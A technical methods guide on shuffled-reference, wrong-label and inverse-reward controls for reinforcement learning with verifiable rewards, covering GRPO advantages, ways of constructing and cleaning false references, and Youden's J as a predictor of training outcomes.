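# Shuffled-reference and wrong-label controls for reinforcement learning with verifiable answers

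## What the control tests and how a verifiable reward works

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers are already known. The model writes its own solutions, a program checks each final answer against a stored one, and training makes the solutions that pass more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open recipe for the later stages of training, introduced the name. The recipe kept the existing objective for learning from human feedback but replaced the learned reward model with a checking function. Most of the work has been in mathematics and code, where answers are easy to check.

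When a model's score on a mathematics test rises after such training, the model may have learned from finding out which of its answers were right. It may instead have learned to finish its solutions in the required form, or to use more often a style of working that it already had and that happens to succeed. The shuffled-reference and wrong-label controls are meant to separate the first explanation from the others. The experimenter trains the same starting model again in the same way, except that the program compares each output with an answer from a different problem (a shuffled reference) or with an answer chosen because it is incorrect (a wrong label). Both trained models then take the same test, marked with true answers. If the second model has improved about as much as the first, the improvement did not require true answers during training.

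### One training step

Take the problem 7 + 5 × 3. Its reference answer, the stored answer that an output has to match, is 22.

Most experiments on this question train the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. At the start of each training step, the model writes several outputs for the same problem. Suppose it writes eight. Four reach 22, two add before multiplying and reach 36, one stops after the multiplication and gives 15, and one miscalculates and gives 21.

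A program then extracts the final answer from each output. It looks in an agreed place, such as inside a box or on a marked last line, and ignores the working above. The extracted answer goes to the verifier, the program or model that decides whether it matches the reference. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) writes the result as z = f(x, y, a), a function of the prompt x, the output y and the reference answer a. In the simplest case, exact match, the function does not use x. It compares two values without working out 7 + 5 × 3. An exact-match verifier therefore runs the same way on a false reference as on a true one, which makes the control easy to set up.

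Each output now has a reward of 1 or 0. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages by comparing each output with the rest of its group. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, define the advantage of output i, in a group of G outputs with rewards r₁ to r_G, in a way that amounts to this:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}, \quad \text{where } m = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_G}{G} \text{ and } s^2 = \frac{(r_1-m)^2 + \dots + (r_G-m)^2}{G}$$

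m is the group's mean reward and s is its standard deviation. If all the rewards are equal, s is zero and the method sets every advantage to zero. In the example, four outputs earn 1 and four earn 0, so m and s are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1 for the outputs that reached 22 and −1 for the others.

When rewards are 0 or 1, the formula depends only on the match rate p, the share of outputs that agree with the reference in use. Each matching output has an advantage of √((1−p)/p), and every other output has −√(p/(1−p)). Training therefore pushes harder towards matching outputs when they are rarer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists this as one of the method's biases, since dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to problems that the model gets almost entirely right or almost entirely wrong.

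Last comes the update. The model's parameters move so that outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and outputs with a negative one less likely. The same advantage applies to every token (word or piece of a word) in the output, so a correct answer that rests on a faulty line of working earns full credit for the faulty line too. A clipping rule limits the size of the incentive. If ρ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its probability when the model wrote the output, the objective uses

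$$\min\{\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\}$$

so that a favoured token gains nothing further once its ratio passes 1 + ε. Many versions also add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Then the next batch of problems comes up and the cycle repeats, usually for some hundreds of steps.

### The same eight outputs against false references

This procedure stays the same when the stored answer changes. The table gives the advantages of the same eight outputs under the true reference, two shuffled references from other problems, and a wrong label that matches the most common mistake.

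| Final answer | Number of outputs | True reference: 22 | Shuffled reference: 140 | Shuffled reference: 15 | Wrong label: 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 4 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| 36 | 2 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.38 | +1.73 |
| 15 | 1 | −1.00 | 0 | +2.65 | −0.58 |
| 21 | 1 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.58 |

Under the wrong label, the training signal changes sign for six of the eight outputs. Training now discourages the four correct solutions and encourages the two that added before multiplying. The outputs that gave 15 and 21 are still penalized, but less than before.

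The shuffled reference 140 does something quite different. No output matches it, all eight rewards are 0, and every advantage is zero. The problem pushes the model nowhere. In the gradient that *DeepSeekMath* gives, the only term left is the penalty, which pulls the model back towards its starting point. The other shuffled reference, 15, coincides with one of the model's mistakes, and because the match is rare that single output receives the largest advantage in the table. So two references produced by the same shuffle can have very different effects, and the difference depends on what the model happens to write. (How experimenters build such references, and which coincidences they try to avoid, is a matter of its own.)

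A wrong label is also different from an inverse reward, which pays 1 for every incorrect answer and 0 for every correct one. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) used both. On the eight outputs above, the inverse reward would give +1 to 36, 15 and 21 and −1 to 22, the reverse of the true-reference column. The program needs the true answer to compute this reward. The wrong label 36 favours one particular mistake, and the program can use it without access to the true answer.

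### Three claims that are easy to run together

Reference binding is the degree to which a reward, and the gain it produces, depends on each problem having its own true answer. People who write about RLVR results often conflate three claims about it, each of which needs its own evidence.

The verifier's code reads the reference answer, which anyone can check in a minute by changing the stored answer and seeing whether the rewards change.

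A reward tracks correctness when correct outputs earn it more often than incorrect ones, which depends on both the code and the data. A verifier can read every reference correctly and still fail to track correctness because the stored answers are wrong (as in the last column of the table) or because the extraction and matching are poor. Su and colleagues found that only 60.3% of the mathematics problems in a set of real exam questions had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. On the rest, a strict rule may reject correct answers because of their wording. A reward can also track correctness without a reference, as when a program checks a claimed root by substituting it back into the equation.

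Inspecting the verifier or the rewards cannot show whether a training run's gain in test accuracy depends on the true answers. That requires a second run, because the claim is partly about what would have happened if the training had been different.

A reward can track correctness even when the training gain doesn't depend on the true answers. Suppose a model gets 7 + 5 × 3 right whenever it finishes, but half its outputs hit the length limit before giving an answer. With 22 as the reference, four of eight outputs receive the reward, and they are exactly the four correct ones. Training teaches the model to finish, and its accuracy on similar problems climbs from about 50% towards 100%. A format reward, which accepts any answer in the required form, would give the same rewards to the same outputs. The advantages and the update would therefore be the same, and the model would learn just as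 much without the true answer.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the matching case for a verifier that reads the reference. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family, on labels that were all incorrect. Every reward came from a comparison with the stored label, so the verifier was certainly reading it. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 24.1 points, against 29.1 points with true answers. The two runs differed in their training problems as well as their labels, because the wrong labels were the model's own majority answers and the run used only problems on which the majority was mistaken. Even so, the 24-point gain from false labels makes it hard to believe that the 29-point gain was mostly due to true ones.

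The same team trained OLMo2-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, with the same set of rewards, and only the true answers produced a significant gain. I think this is the most useful thing to know about reference binding before running a control.

The verifier and the data determine whether a reward depends on correct answers. Whether a model's gain depends on them is also affected by the model itself, and can change as that model is trained further. Mao and colleagues trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 on synthetic arithmetic. At the end of pre-training, rewards based on true answers produced a mean gain of 79.5 points, while rewards assigned by coin toss produced only 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of training, the mean gain from random rewards was 26.8 points, though this was mostly due to four of the eight runs. A good control result on one model is therefore weak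 evidence about another.

### Where the control comes from, and one difference

The control descends from the permutation test, which R. A. Fisher and E. J. G. Pitman developed in the 1930s. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, apply the test to classifiers by repeatedly shuffling the labels among the data points and retraining, then counting how often a classifier does as well on shuffled labels as on the real ones. The null hypothesis, in the wording of *Classifier Selection with Permutation Tests* (2017), is that the data and the labels are independent. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) still retrains for every permutation and notes that with M labelings the p-value cannot fall below 1/M. An RLVR experimenter would therefore need nineteen shuffled runs in addition to the true one to reach 0.05, which is a lot of training, so experimenters usually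 have to compare the sizes of the gains instead of computing a p-value. The control also has a precedent in deep learning. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image classifiers on random labels. One small network fitted every random label in CIFAR10, a collection of images in ten classes, but then scored 9.78% on the test images, about the same as guessing; with true labels and the same settings it scored 85.75%. Training without true labels can produce gains in that field too, as *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) found when pre-training on random labels helped some networks that later trained on fresh images.

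Supervised learning differs from RLVR in how a label affects training. A supervised label enters the loss directly, so the update raises the probability of whatever label an image carries, even if the network would never have guessed it. This is how the network of Zhang and colleagues could fit every label. In RLVR with a reward of 0 or 1, a label affects training only if the model produces an output that matches it. No output matched the reference 140 in the table, so that reference had no effect on training.

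A shuffled run may therefore contain far fewer effective updates than the true run. If it shows no gain, the model may have lacked correct information or may have hardly trained. The model that failed to finish half its solutions shows how this can mislead. Its true references taught it only to finish, which a format reward would have taught equally well. But when its outputs are scored against 140, none match and the gain vanishes, so the experimenter may wrongly conclude that the model needed the true answers.

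## Building shuffled references and wrong labels

Every method of making false references changes more than whether the stored answer is correct. A shuffle may attach a fraction to a problem whose answer is a whole number, and a set built from the model's own mistakes may over-represent the problems it finds hardest. These unintended changes could also explain a difference between the two training runs, so the experimenter needs to know what each method preserves and what it changes.

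### Shuffling the whole answer column

The simplest method is to shuffle the answers among the problems in the dataset. This changes only the pairing, so each answer still occurs as many times as before. The shuffle doesn't consider whether an answer suits its new problem.

In this hypothetical example, the starting model has written 16 outputs for each of eight problems. The fourth column of the table shows how many outputs were correct for each problem, and the last three columns show false references from three versions of the shuffle.

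| No. | Problem | True answer | Correct of 16 | Raw shuffle | After repair | Within type and difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 + 5 × 3 | 22 | 8 | 140 | 1/4 | 15 |
| 2 | Number of pairs among six people | 15 | 11 | 15 | 11/36 | 22 |
| 3 | 1² + 2² + … + 7² | 140 | 3 | 5/36 | 5/36 | 15 |
| 4 | Number of divisors of 144 | 15 | 2 | 22 | 22 | 140 |
| 5 | Chance of two heads from two coins | 1/4 | 13 | 1/4 | 140 | 5/12 |
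| 6 | Chance that two dice total 8 | 5/36 | 4 | 11/36 | 15 | 11/36 |
| 7 | 3/4 − 1/3 | 5/12 | 10 | 15 | 15 | 1/4 |
| 8 | Chance of at least one six from two dice | 11/36 | 5 | 5/12 | 5/12 | 5/36 |

In the raw shuffle, problem 5 kept its own answer, which makes it a fixed point. Each of n items has a 1/n chance of keeping its place, so a random permutation has one fixed point on average, whether n is 8 or 8,000. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (2026) trains a model on problems shown beside a wrong draft solution to some other problem. To remove fixed points, it draws a random permutation and then makes the fewest swaps that leave no item in its own place. The result is a derangement, a permutation without fixed points.

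One fixed point among 8,000 problems would hardly matter. Equal answers are a bigger worry, and a derangement does nothing about them. In the raw shuffle, problem 2 received its reference from problem 4, so a check on positions passes it, but both answers are 15 and the reference is still true. If f_a is the share of problems whose answer is a, a problem has that answer with probability f_a and receives it with roughly the same probability, so

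$$\text{expected share of true references} = \sum_a f_a^2$$

For the eight problems, the sum is (1/4)² + 6 × (1/8)², or about 0.16, so a shuffle leaves an average of 1.25 references true. The share is larger for multiple-choice questions with four equally frequent options, where a shuffle leaves about a quarter of the references true.

In free-form mathematics, by contrast, shuffling leaves few labels correct. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), which trains models without using true answers, reports that about 2.4% of the true answers in its data equal 1. In 10,000 such problems, 240 would have the answer 1, and about six of those would receive another 1 after a shuffle and so keep a correct label. Each of the other common answers would add a few more correct labels.

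The experimenter should therefore compare values and ignore positions. The training verifier can catch most matches. The experimenter gives it the false reference as the model's answer and the true one as the reference, and rejects the pair if it passes. A verifier that misses 0.25 as a match for 1/4 will miss it here too, which becomes a serious problem with wrong labels. Redrawing the whole column until every pair fails works for eight problems, but in a large set with fifty expected collisions the chance of a clean draw is around e⁻⁵⁰. It is quicker to swap the colliding references with those of other problems. In the sixth column of the table, problem 5 has exchanged references with problem 1, and problem 2 with problem 6, and all eight references are now false. An assignment with every reference false exists as long as no single answer belongs to more than half of the problems.

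Rejecting every collision is a mistake when the answers are chosen from a few options. On yes-or-no questions, it flips every label, so the shuffled run becomes an inverse-reward run. With four options, the reference is never the correct one, so it still gives some information about the correct answer. For option letters, it is safer to keep the chance collisions and report the share of references that are still correct.

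### Shuffling within type and difficulty

The repaired shuffle also gives six of the eight problems the wrong kind of reference, either a fraction for a counting problem or a whole number for a probability. A model that works out 7 + 5 × 3 will almost never answer 1/4, so that reference will produce almost no rewards.

The shuffle in the last column of the table avoids this by permuting answers only among problems of the same answer type and similar difficulty. It separates whole numbers from fractions, and problems with at least eight correct outputs from the rest. Each group keeps the same set of answers, so the shuffle preserves any tendency for harder problems to have larger answers. It breaks only the link between each answer and its own problem. Problem 1 now has the reference 15, which the model does sometimes produce.

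Difficulty should be measured from the starting model's own outputs. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, sampled 16 outputs per problem, discarded problems with none or all correct, and drew equally from the remaining difficulty levels. The number of correct outputs per problem can also define the groups for a shuffle. *ReplayLens* (2026), an audit of whether software agents use recorded outcomes, gives a precedent for shuffling within groups. It permuted labels separately within each of 192 training blocks, so every block kept its own label counts, and repeated this with five independent permutations. It also reported how many pairs no longer matched under each permutation, a number more RLVR papers should report.

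Small groups leave few ways to shuffle the answers. Each group in the table holds two problems, so the only derangement is to swap their answers. If problems 2 and 4 had been equally difficult, they would have formed a group in which both answers were 15, and swapping them would have left both labels correct. Merging neighbouring levels of difficulty usually solves this.

Tighter matching also tends to shrink the effect that the control measures. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) shows this in a different setting, where the question is whether a model benefits from a particular user's history. Replacing the history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 points on average over three seeds. The authors then gave each user a similar partner. They scored the similarity of every pair of users, ruled out pairing anyone with themselves, and solved for the assignment with the highest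 total similarity. The drop was then only 3.6 points, and with composite histories built to be closer still it was 1.2. Nothing about the model had changed. A shuffle within narrow groups answers a narrower question than a shuffle of the whole column, and the two reference effects aren't interchangeable. (The assignment method is also handy for repairing a shuffle, since the experimenter can forbid any pair whose answers are equal.)

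### A fresh permutation at each epoch

Training usually passes over the dataset several times. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) trained for three epochs on wrong labels, so each problem appeared three times with the same wrong label. A model can begin to memorize such pairs. To prevent this, the experimenter can draw a new permutation of the answers at the start of each epoch. This keeps the same problems and the same pool of answers, but no longer ties each problem to one wrong answer.

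*WildSci* (2026), which trains models on multiple-choice science questions, keeps the true labels but reorders the options in every epoch so that the model can't memorize their positions. The correct label moves with its option. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* instead drew its derangement once and kept it throughout training.

Whether to keep one permutation or draw a new one each epoch depends on what the shuffled run has to resemble. A fixed permutation more closely matches training on true references, which don't change between epochs, and leaves the model the same opportunity to memorize. Drawing a new permutation each epoch shows what effect training has when there are no stable references to memorize. Under a fixed permutation, a problem whose assigned reference the model never writes is likely to produce no reward for the whole run. With a new permutation,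 that problem gets a new reference in the next epoch and may then produce a reward. Each new permutation needs its own check for collisions.

### Small perturbations and random integers

You can also make a wrong label by altering the true answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) did this on a set of about 1,200 problems to test how much label noise RLVR tolerates. It added or subtracted a number within 10 and randomly changed the sign. For fractions, it altered the numerator and denominator in the same way.

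Perturbation changes the exact value of an answer but little else. It preserves the type of answer and, for large numbers, the approximate size, so the label still contains a good deal of information about the correct answer. Perturbation can also produce faulty labels that a quick look at the code won't reveal. Some are still correct. For example, adding 1 to the numerator of 1/2 and 2 to its denominator gives 2/4, which is the same number, and changing the sign of 5 gives another solution of x² = 25. Other labels are wrong, but no sensible output will match them, such as −3 for a number of people.

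The perturbations should also vary from problem to problem. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) measured the direction in which a batch of examples pushes the model's parameters. Flipping up to 30% of the true labels at random left that direction intact, while flipping the same fraction by one shared rule destroyed it. Independent errors largely cancel across a batch, but errors of one kind add up. Adding 1 to every true answer would therefore test how the model responds to a consistent false rule rather than to random error.

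To simulate completely mismatched labels, Zhu and Kang replaced each problem's answer with a random whole number from 1 to 1,000. The main difference from a shuffle is that this doesn't preserve the types, sizes or frequencies of the original answers. It also produces fewer correct labels by chance. A shuffle of the data in *Don't Peek at the Answer* would give 1 to 2.4% of problems their own reference answer, while a random draw would do so for about 0.1% of problems whose answers are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Real answers and models' wrong answers both tend to be small, so a model's outputs will probably match random integers less often than shuffled answers.

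### The model's own wrong answers, and the inverse reward

A model is most likely to match a wrong label when the label is one of its own mistakes. Shao and colleagues used wrong labels of this kind. Each was the majority answer among 64 outputs sampled before training, and it stayed the same throughout. They call the resulting reward the "incorrect reward", which is easy to mistake for an inverse reward.

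This recipe produces labels of the right type that the model could easily generate. Its drawback is that it keeps only the problems for which the majority vote is wrong.

Rahman and colleagues avoided the difficulty by replacing the true answer with the model's most frequent incorrect one, even where the majority answer was correct. They did this for a chosen share of the training problems, from none to 90%, and used the same problems at every noise level. They had already dropped every problem that the model got right 16 times out of 16, so each remaining problem had at least one incorrect output to draw on. This is the better design for a control because the two runs differ only in their references, although the wrong labels appear a little less often in the model's outputs than majority answers would.

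An inverse reward keeps the problems and answers unchanged and reverses only the sign of the training signal. The experimenter has to decide how to score an output with no readable answer. If the code computes one minus the usual reward, an output that hits the length limit before giving an answer receives 1, and training will encourage more of them. Rewarding only incorrect answers that the program extracted prevents this. A correct answer in an unusual form is harder to handle, because a verifier that fails to recognize it as correct will reward it.

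### Checking that wrong labels are wrong

Zhu and Kang examined the wrong labels that Shao and colleagues had used. They drew 20 at random and found that 8 were correct.

One cause was that the dataset stores only one answer even when a problem has several valid ones. If a problem asks for a prime between 20 and 30 and the stored answer is 23, a model that answers 29 is right, but a program that compares its answer with the stored one will record 29 as a wrong label. The other cause was weak equivalence checking, which sometimes failed to recognize the stored answer when the model wrote it differently.

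Both faults occur in ordinary RLVR data, where they deny reward to a few correct outputs. Selecting problems whose majority answer is marked wrong makes both faults more common. Suppose a model's majority answer is right on 700 of 1,000 problems, and the checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers. The filter then keeps the 300 problems the model got wrong and 35 that it got right, so more than 10% of the selected problems are there by mistake. That share rises as the model improves. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled Qwen2.5-3B 64 times on each MATH-500 problem and found that the answers the model gave most often were mostly correct. So when a large majority of outputs agree on an answer that the dataset marks as wrong, the dataset may well be at fault.

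Zhu and Kang then cleaned the whole set in four steps:

1. They gave GPT-5 Pro each problem with its stored answer and asked for every valid answer.
2. A symbolic checker, math-verify, compared the supposedly wrong label with each answer on that list.
3. GPT-5 judged the labels that still looked wrong, in case the checker had missed an equivalent form.
4. They read 100 of the judgements themselves, added any kind of error they found to the judge's instructions, and ran it again with a new sample. They went through two rounds of this.

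GPT-5 Pro found that the stored answers were incomplete for 9.0% of the set. Removing these problems and the failures of equivalence checking cut the set by 16.4%, leaving 12,769 problems. In the cleaned data, wrong labels did no better than a format reward, so the contamination matters. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary by the investment firm's research group, which partly funded the work, announces the release of the cleaned labels and the training scripts. Anyone who reuses these labels will be using mistakes made by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and another model will often make different ones.

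Under its deliberately generous instructions, the judge accepts a long decimal in place of 4√2, an unsimplified sum in place of its total, and any one of several valid answers. This leniency is right because wrongly calling a label correct loses the experimenter only one problem, whereas missing a correct label leaves a true answer in the control. By the same reasoning, Zhu and Kang argue that invented answers in GPT-5 Pro's list do no harm beyond shrinking the dataset.

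The judge can pass a correct label as wrong, even if it compares perfectly, when GPT-5 Pro leaves a valid answer off its list. The final hand check found no errors in 100 judgements. That puts the judge's error rate below about 3% with 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.03)¹⁰⁰ is close to 0.05, but 3% of the 12,769 problems would still be about 380. The first audit also fits poorly with the final figure. If only 16.4% of the original labels were correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct ones only about one time in a hundred. Either the sample was unlucky or the pipeline missed some correct labels, and Zhu and Kang write "at least 16%". The cleaned set is certainly much better than the original, but it may still contain true answers.

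### Matching word counts and difficulty exactly

Even a careful shuffle matches most properties only on average. *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) describes a control that matches several of them exactly. A student model was trained on a teacher model's one-word answers to 5,664 prompts, each offering two ordinary words such as "jacket" and "tie". The starting model chose either word with nearly equal probability. The experiment tested whether the teacher's choices carried information about its coding ability, so the control had to break the link between prompts and choices while leaving everything else unchanged.

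An ordinary shuffle in this experiment permutes whether the teacher chose the first or the second word. That preserves the share of second-word choices, but it changes how often each individual word appears as a label. The stricter control, which the authors call an exact nuisance-matched permutation, may give a prompt only one of its own two words and has to satisfy three conditions:

- Every word appears as a label exactly as often as it did in the teacher's answers.
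- Within each band of difficulty, defined by how close the starting model was to a tie, the labels contradict the starting model's choice exactly as often as the teacher's did.
- The labels agree with the teacher on half of the prompts.

A computer can search for such an assignment as an integer program, a set of equations whose unknowns are all 0 or 1. The search takes only seconds, though some datasets have no solution. The 50% target is a design choice. With two words per prompt, zero agreement would have reversed every choice the teacher made, and the same problem arises with yes-or-no questions.

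The stricter design made little difference to the result. On a coding test, the student trained on the real pairings scored 5.34 points above the exact control and 5.03 points above the ordinary shuffle, and the 95% interval around each figure spans more than 8 points. This is some evidence that simple shuffles are adequate, although it comes from supervised learning rather than RLVR.

In RLVR, the property most worth matching is the match rate, meaning how often the starting model's outputs agree with the references. Ideally, the shuffled references would have the same match rate as the true ones in every difficulty band, but this is usually impossible in mathematics because a model seldom answers one problem with the solution to another. A more modest approach is to swap references only between problems with the same answer type and difficulty band, exclude swaps that give a problem a reference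 equal to its true answer, and choose the remaining assignment with the highest match rate. If most problems still have no match, the model's own wrong answers are a better source of false references.

### Checklist

- Choose the problems first and use the same ones in both runs. If a recipe discards problems, discard them from the true-reference run as well.
- Write the false references to a file before training begins, with the random seed and the source of each answer. Save one file per epoch if the permutation changes.
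- Compare every false reference with the true answer by value, using the training verifier and a more generous check. For free-form answers, repair the collisions. For option letters, leave them in and report the share that stayed true.
- Count the references that changed type, and the problems for which at least one of the starting model's outputs matches the new reference.
- Draw each perturbation independently. Throw out results that equal the true answer, satisfy the problem in another way, or could not be an answer at all.
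- For labels taken from the model's outputs, list all the valid answers to each problem before calling any label wrong. Read a random 100 by hand to estimate the error rate, then read the labels on which the model agreed most strongly, because correct answers are most likely to be hiding there.
- For an inverse reward, settle what an output without a readable answer earns, and test the code on one.
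- If the budget allows a second shuffled run, use a new permutation for it as well as a new training seed.

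## Working out what signal a false reference still carries

When a false reference matches some of the model's outputs, those outputs are rewarded, so training still pushes the model in some direction. The experimenter can estimate the direction and strength of that push before training from a sample of the starting model's outputs. The estimate uses, for each problem, the share of outputs that are correct (p) and the share that match the reference (m, the match rate). These shares are equal when the reference is true.

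### Covariance and Youden's J

Let C be 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, and let R be the reward. Their covariance is positive when correct outputs earn the reward more often than incorrect ones:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(R, C) = E[RC] - E[R]\,E[C]$$

With a true reference, R and C are the same, and the covariance is p(1 − p). Now suppose that the problem has a single right answer and the reference is wrong. No output can be correct and also match the reference, so E[RC] is zero. Since E[R] = m and E[C] = p,

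$$\operatorname{Cov}(R, C) = -mp$$

A wrong reference therefore works against correct answers whenever the model sometimes solves the problem and sometimes matches the reference.

The covariance also depends on how hard the problem is, which makes problems difficult to compare. Youden's J, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, removes that dependence. It is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which here means the share of correct outputs that earn the reward minus the share of incorrect outputs that do. For a wrong reference the true-positive rate is zero and the false-positive rate is m/(1 − p), so

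$$J = -\frac{m}{1-p}$$

For any reward of 0 or 1, the covariance equals p(1 − p)J, so the two always agree in sign.

Of the eight earlier outputs to 7 + 5 × 3, four are correct and two match the wrong label 36, which gives a covariance of −0.125 and a J of −0.5. One output matches the shuffled reference 15, so its J is −0.25. None match 140, so its J is zero.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how J affects training. If a checker's errors depend only on whether an output is correct, the expected reward is J × C plus the false-positive rate. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant and leaves the true signal multiplied by J. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, so on average the advantage of correct outputs minus that of incorrect ones is J/σ. For the label 36, this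 difference is −0.5/0.43, or about −1.15, with correct outputs at −0.58 and incorrect ones averaging +0.58.

### What the sign of J predicts

In the theory of Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, the sign of J decides how GRPO training ends. They treat each problem separately and sort the outputs into a small number of recurring solution paths, some correct and some incorrect. The checker rejects a fixed share of correct outputs and accepts a fixed share of incorrect ones, at random. A path with an above-average reward then gains probability at the expense of the rest, as a fitter type does in models of natural selection. Rewritten for the share of correct outputs, their equation is

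$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,\big[p(1-p)\big]^2 K$$

where η is the learning rate and K is a positive number that is larger when the outputs concentrate on a few paths. Only J can be negative, which leads to three predictions:

- If J is positive, accuracy climbs towards 100%. Errors in the checker slow the climb without changing where it ends. At J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect checker.
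- If J is zero, accuracy drifts at random.
- If J is negative, accuracy falls towards zero.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model weakens these effects, so accuracy settles above its starting level when J is positive and below it when J is negative. Clipping does not change the leading term if the steps are small.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems for two passes, with eight outputs per problem and no drift penalty. They ran the unit tests, then flipped some of the verdicts at random. Each row below averages five runs.

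| J | Incorrect outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Final accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The effects have the predicted signs, but their sizes are not proportional to J. A J of −0.1 nearly wiped out the model's ability in the time a J of +0.3 took to add two or three points. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening model writes longer outputs, which hit the length limit and earn nothing even when they would have been right, so J drops further. They tested only one negative value, and two passes are too few to tell whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

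The two rows at J = 0.3 show that J alone doesn't determine how strong the initial push is. At the starting accuracy of about 13%, the checker that accepts no incorrect outputs rewards about 4% of all outputs, so σ is about 0.19. The checker that accepts 70% of incorrect outputs rewards about 74% of all outputs, so σ is about 0.44. The equation therefore gives the first checker an initial push more than twice as strong as the second's.

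A wrong label also violates the theory's assumption that all incorrect paths have the same expected advantage. The label 36 always rewards one mistake and never the others. This can temporarily reverse the prediction. Suppose 20% of outputs are correct, 10% match the wrong label, and the other 70% share a different wrong answer. J is −0.125, so accuracy should fall. But in the update rule that Rad and colleagues start from, an answer's score changes in proportion to its advantage times its current share. The correct answer and the common mistake both have an advantage of −0.33, but the common mistake's score falls far more because its share is larger. Some of the probability it loses goes to the label and some to the correct answer, so accuracy rises at first. This is a toy calculation with three answers, and outputs matching the label eventually dominate, but real training runs often stop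 long before that point.

Even with random errors, training doesn't always go as J predicts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, includes an experiment that reversed the rewards on a fixed share of questions. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of questions reversed, a J of 0.2, compared with 75.9% with none reversed. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. So the sign of J is a sensible first guess about how a run will go, but the outcome can also depend on the model.

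### Option letters, random rewards and inverse rewards

J is easy to calculate for multiple-choice questions. Suppose there are four options and the model's errors fall evenly on the three wrong ones. A deliberately wrong letter matches a third of the incorrect outputs and none of the correct ones, so J is −1/3 however often the model is right. With k options, J is −1/(k − 1), or −1 for yes-or-no questions.

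A plain shuffle of the letters behaves differently because it leaves about a quarter of them true. The true letters have a J of 1 and the rest have a J of −1/3, so the average is zero. The two effects cancel exactly in the covariance but only approximately in GRPO, because dividing by σ gives more weight to references that few outputs match. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the advantage of correct over incorrect outputs averages about −0.29 in large groups, compared with +2.18 with true letters.

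In free-form mathematics, false references produce so little signal that a few accidentally true ones can cancel it. With p = 0.5 and m = 0.02, a false reference has a J of −0.04. The average J is zero when 3.8% of the references are true, and above that share the "false" dataset favours correct answers.

| Reward | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reference | 1 | 0 | 1 |
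| Wrong reference, free-form answer | 0 | m/(1 − p) | −m/(1 − p) |
| Wrong letter, four options | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Shuffled letters, four options, on average | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Random reward, paid with probability q | q | q | 0 |
| Inverse reward | 0 | 1 | −1 |

A random reward and a set of shuffled letters both have an average J of zero, but they carry different information. Each shuffled letter favours a particular option, and these effects cancel only across many questions, whereas a random reward favours no option on any question. Mao and colleagues prove that the reward contains no information about correctness if a coin toss sets it independently of the problem, the output and everything before it. Replacing the true answers with any others would then leave the distribution of possible training runs unchanged. The proof also requires that no decision during training depends on the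 answers. Choosing the checkpoint that scores best on questions with true answers reintroduces some of that information.

Accuracy can still change when the reward carries no information. "No systematic improvement" at J = 0 describes only the direction in which the reward pushes. Mao and colleagues tested twelve checkpoints from the middle stage of OLMo-2's training, and the mean gain of 26.8 points mentioned earlier was the largest they found. Only three of the twelve gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. Clipping bias is one proposed cause of these changes.

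An inverse reward contains exactly as much information as the true reward, since subtracting either from 1 gives the other. A wrong reference answer carries less information, because it rules out only one option on a four-option question, or one possibility among thousands on a free-form question. So if an inverse reward lowers accuracy and a shuffled reference doesn't, the two results don't conflict.

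### How a false reference can teach form

J describes the signal about correctness. A reward can also favour any other feature that the matching outputs share. For example, every matching output contains an answer that the program could read.

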